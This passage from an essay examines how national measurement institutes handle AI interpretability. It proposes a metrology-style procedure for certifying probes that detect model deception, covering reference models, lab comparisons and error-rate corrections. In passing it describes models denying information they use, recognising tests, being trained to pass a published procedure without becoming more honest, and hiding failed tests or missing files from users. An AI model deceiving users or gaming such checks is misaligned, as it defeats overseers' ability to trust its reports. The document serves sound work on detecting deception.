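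The draft's treatment of uncertainty would need additions to cover probes. According to the Princeton comment, the draft identifies two sources of variation in a benchmark score: the random draws a model makes as it writes, and the choice of test questions. If a probe reads a fixed text, the random draws no longer matter, but the choice of texts still does. The results also depend on the layer the probe reads, the examples used to train it and the threshold for an alarm, none of which affects an ordinary benchmark.

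The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to widen the draft to cover reliability, not interpretability. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. They asked for repeated runs, reworded prompts and checks on whether a model can predict its own failures, all of which an evaluator can do using only the model's outputs.

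NIST's other recent work has a similar emphasis. It has published a statistical method for stating the uncertainty of benchmark scores, illustrated with results from 22 models. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for assessing what AI systems do in practice. The tests that CAISI listed in March 2026 covered general ability, skills useful for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons, Chinese models, and how easily attackers can hijack agents. CAISI plans guidance on further types of evaluation, so it could still publish a separate document on measurements from activations.

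### Britain's Centre for AI Measurement

NPL announced on 29 January 2026 that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement, which the government is funding to help bring AI testing tools to market. The contract notice, Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists a value of £10.5 million excluding VAT, or £12.6 million including it, from April 2026 to March 2030. The government awarded the contract directly to NPL on the grounds that no other supplier could reasonably do the work.

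The contract requires NPL to set up the Centre, run research on good practice and performance measures with a focus on highly capable systems, help companies develop and check assurance products, and share knowledge with industry and foreign partners. The word "interpretability" does not appear in the notice. The published performance targets mostly measure activity, such as at least three research outputs a year.

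The Centre's published programme does not mention interpretability either. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the page for an event on 10 November 2026, describes three areas of work: the science of AI testing, support for companies, and coordination. The first includes defining what a test measures and quantifying its uncertainty. Research on probes lacks both, but the page applies them to AI "performance and behaviour". The agenda included two short talks on measurement protocols and a panel discussion with a deputy director of AISI, whose researchers study activations.

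NPL may not have settled its priorities. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the Centre asked for evidence in September to help it decide which testing problems to take on first. The call closed on 9 October. NPL could choose probes under the contract, since its research task covers evaluation measures for highly capable AI in general.

Limited funding and NPL's own preferences make this less likely. The contract is worth about £2.6 million a year for all four tasks, and reference models are expensive. *Getting the measure of AI*, NPL's set of principles drawn from expert opinion, includes explainability alongside a call to "shift from measuring models to measuring real world impacts". That is sensible advice for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but it directs attention away from measuring activations.

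### Interpretability for scientific instruments

European metrologists have given interpretability a much more prominent place, for a different purpose. *EMN for Mathematics and Statistics Strategic Research Agenda* (Heidenreich, Bär and colleagues, 2023) sets out ten years of research for a network of 15 national and designated institutes. Interpretability is one of the agenda's four AI topics, alongside uncertainty, robustness and quality control. The agenda defines interpretability as how easily a person can understand the reasons for a model's prediction.

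Their main concern is machine learning inside measuring instruments. Institutes already use it, or want to, to size nanoparticles in microscope images, estimate battery health and decide when a thermocouple needs recalibration. A metrologist normally has a physical model of how an instrument works and can calculate how errors in its inputs affect the result. A neural network provides no such model. Heidenreich and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can be confident that a network will work on new data unless its predictions make physical sense.

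The agenda's plan for 2023 to 2027 is to adapt existing explanation methods, most of them designed for classifying images, to networks that output a quantity such as a length. The plan also includes test data and scores for comparing the methods. From 2028 to 2033, the emphasis moves to networks designed to be interpretable, for instance by building in known physical laws. Some existing methods, such as LIME, work from outside the model, while others use its internal values to trace a prediction back through the network's layers.

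One of the agenda's examples could be useful well beyond scientific instruments. A mass spectrometer breaks a sample into charged molecules and plots them by mass on a graph with many peaks. If a network uses these graphs to sort samples into healthy and diseased tissue, a chemist needs to know which peaks it used. Heidenreich and colleagues propose testing explanation methods on artificial data in which the scientists know exactly what differs between the groups. If the only difference is the height of one peak and the network sorts the samples almost perfectly, it must be using that peak, so an explanation method that points to another is wrong. Researchers have no test this clean for deception, because they cannot make a lie the only difference between two sets of conversations.

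The agenda dates from July 2023 and does not cover what a language model believes or intends. Its secondary aim, to work out how traceability, calibration and uncertainty could inform rules for AI in general, is more relevant to a regulator who wants to use probes.

### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The British government said in its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the new name reflected the members' priorities.

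The members had just compared their views on testing at a meeting in San Diego. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, such as setting clear objectives and making results repeatable, and five open questions, such as how much evaluators should disclose. None of these points or questions is about model internals.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests of what a model can do. It recommends that they define the concept they are measuring, try out prompts on questions not used for the final score, run each question several times, and keep full logs. The guidance excludes propensity evaluations, which estimate how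 likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Deception is mostly a matter of propensity, so even behavioural tests for it are out of scope.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions internal states once, in connection with models that recognise tests. Under the guidance, if a model writes that it is being tested, evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect the results. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and the guidance describes measuring this as an open line of research. Probes and sparse autoencoders are obvious candidates for measuring it, but the guidance says members will focus next on agents.

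### Why outputs come first

| Programme | Main subject | Place of model internals |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's list of questions | Measuring AI systems in general | One question in 21 |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Outside the stated focus |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Testing and assurance | No mention in the contract notice or published programme |
| European metrology agenda | Machine learning in scientific measurement | One of four AI topics, without language models in view |
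| International Network's guidance | Automated tests of capability | An open research problem, in connection with awareness of tests |

Almost all of this work concerns outputs, for good reasons. Most evaluators have only black-box access. Any model can attempt a mathematics question, which has an agreed answer, whereas a probe has to be built for a particular model. Benchmarks also have many basic faults that the institutes can fix now, such as scores without a margin of error.

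The European Commission can already demand access to activations, and Google and Anthropic run probes on live traffic, but none of these national measurement programmes has published a plan for a standard way to check what a probe measures. AI Forge, which CAISI helps to run, funds new methods but does not produce such standards. Reference models and comparisons between laboratories take years to organise, so an institute would have to start well before a regulator needed them.

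### From a probe's score to a measurement

Suppose a probe gives a model's reply a deception score of 0.83. On its own, this number means only that the model's activations lie some way along a direction the probe learned. To turn such scores into a measurement, an institute would first have to define the measurand, the exact quantity it wants to know. One possible definition is the share of a model's replies, in a specified set of conversations, in which it denies having information that it uses in other tasks. A model that addresses a user as a woman and then denies knowing her gender would count, but a model that plays a villain in a story or misleads people with true statements would not. Because the definition refers to what the model does, nobody has to settle what it believes.

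The institute would then need reference models with known behaviour. It could train one copy of a model to use the information and deny having it, and another to use it and admit doing so. Laboratories around the world could share both models as files, which can be copied exactly, whereas physical standards made of steel or platinum wear.

They also have a serious disadvantage, which is that a probe for one language model normally can't read another, because the same concept lies in a different direction in each model's activations. A thermometer checked in melting ice, by contrast, will also work in a patient's mouth. The institute would therefore have to share not only the finished models but also the training examples and settings that turn any model into a matching pair of references. A developer could use these to turn copies of its new model into references and test its probe on them.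 The extra training may shift the activations, so the probe might work better or worse on the copies than on the original. The statement of uncertainty should include that possibility.

The procedure must specify every choice that could change the result, including the layer, the tokens, the wording of the conversations and the threshold. These choices can matter a great deal, as Cooney, Africa and Irving found when they corrected the threshold of Apollo's probe. It must also specify how the computer stores the model's weights. The International Network's guidance warns that companies running the same model for customers may round its weights differently, which can change its behaviour.

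Several laboratories have to follow the written procedure independently to find out whether it is complete. In *The Future of Metrology*, Brown, Bunch and colleagues (2025) expect organising such comparisons to become a larger part of the institutes' work. Suppose five laboratories each test the probe on 200 fresh lies from the same recipe, and it detects 190, 186, 193, 189 and 168 of them. Chance could explain the differences among the first four results. But if the probe's true detection rate were also 95 per cent in the fifth laboratory, it would miss 32 or more lies in fewer than one in a million such tests. The staff would have to look for a cause, perhaps a different version of the weights, and the institute would then add the missing instruction to the procedure.

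The first laboratory's 190 detections out of 200 give a rate of 95 per cent. For a detection rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ cases, a standard formula for the 95 per cent interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a probe catches 95 per cent of 200 lies ($\hat{p} = 0.95$, $n = 200$), the confidence interval runs from about 91 to 97 per cent. This accounts only for chance variation in which lies the laboratory used. If laboratories that follow the procedure correctly still typically differ by 3 percentage points, the lower end falls to roughly 88 per cent. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 lies cover only ten subjects, and the probe tends to catch all or none of the lies on a subject, the test provides little more information than ten independent cases would.

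A detection rate describes the probe, whereas the measurand describes the model, so one more step is necessary. If the probe detects a share $s$ of lies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest replies, and the true share of lies is $r$, then it will flag a share $q = sr + f(1-r)$ of all replies. Rearranging gives

$$r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

This formula corrects the probe's results for its known error rates, much as calibration corrects a thermocouple's readings. If the probe flags 3 per cent of a new model's replies, and $s$ is 95 per cent and $f$ is 1 per cent, then an estimated 2.1 per cent of the replies are lies.

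The uncertainty in $s$ hardly affects this estimate, which stays between 2.1 and 2.2 per cent whether $s$ is 91 or 97. The false positive rate matters much more, and researchers who report only how many lies a probe catches leave it out. If the laboratory found 10 false alarms among 1,000 honest replies, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, which would put the estimated share of lies between about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent. Collecting more honest replies would therefore improve the measurement more than collecting more lies.

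A certificate could then report that, under version 1 of the procedure, an identified copy of the model denied having information it was using in 2.1 per cent of the specified conversations, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Another laboratory could repeat the work and dispute the result, which it could not usefully do if given only a score of 0.83. The certificate would not cover other kinds of lie, because probes often fail on them.

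### Can a procedure define deception?

Many researchers would say that treating interpretability as metrology gives it the authority of physics, even though it does not measure a physical quantity. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that measurements of hardware, such as the amount of computation, can follow metrology, but that deciding whether a model is scheming may have more in common with psychological testing. Unlike temperature, deception has no unit and no theory that explains why different instruments would agree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats metrology as a research priority, but it also warns that existing tests often measure abstract concepts such as deception poorly.

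Metrologists have long worked with quantities defined only by the procedure used to measure them. In the Rockwell C test for the hardness of steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal under a light load, adds a heavy load, removes the heavy load, and records how much deeper the cone has sunk. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 millimetres of added depth, so a depth of 0.08 millimetres gives 60. Engineers in different countries get matching results without having to decide what hardness really is, because they follow the same written standard and check their machines on steel blocks of certified hardness.

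Brown and colleagues call such measurements "method defined" and expect them to become more common, especially in complex systems, including AI. When a measurement has no link to the International System of Units, they accept traceability to an agreed written standard. They leave open whether AI will need new approaches to traceability.

This answers the complaint about units. An institute could publish a procedure for measuring one kind of denial, and laboratories could get matching results from it. But matching results would not establish that the procedure measures deception. Brown and colleagues warn that proxy measurements can lead to unreliable decisions, and want metrologists to find out how well each proxy matches the property of interest. Psychological testing has methods for checking this, so it is less opposed to metrology than the objection implies.

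The name of the quantity matters too. Another common test of steel, the Vickers test, presses a diamond pyramid into the metal and measures the width of the dent. No exact formula converts one scale to the other, so engineers state which they used. A certificate for the measurand above should similarly report the rate of "denials under procedure 1" and avoid the word "deception", because buyers would take it to cover every way a model might mislead them.

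Unlike steel, a model can also be trained against a published procedure, and it may then pass without becoming more honest. Keeping the whole procedure secret would prevent this, but then no other laboratory could repeat the measurement. The institute could publish the procedure and keep only the test conversations secret, as NIST did with its hidden models in TrojAI. It would have to replace the conversations regularly and check that each new set gave the same results as the old one on models trained on neither.

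Engineers rely on hardness numbers because long experience has shown that they help predict how a part will wear. A score for denials would need similar evidence that it helps predict how a model will behave. An institute could measure twenty models before release, wait a year, and see whether those with higher scores had more often hidden failed tests or missing files from their users. If they had not, the score would be of little use to a regulator, even if different laboratories' measurements agreed closely.
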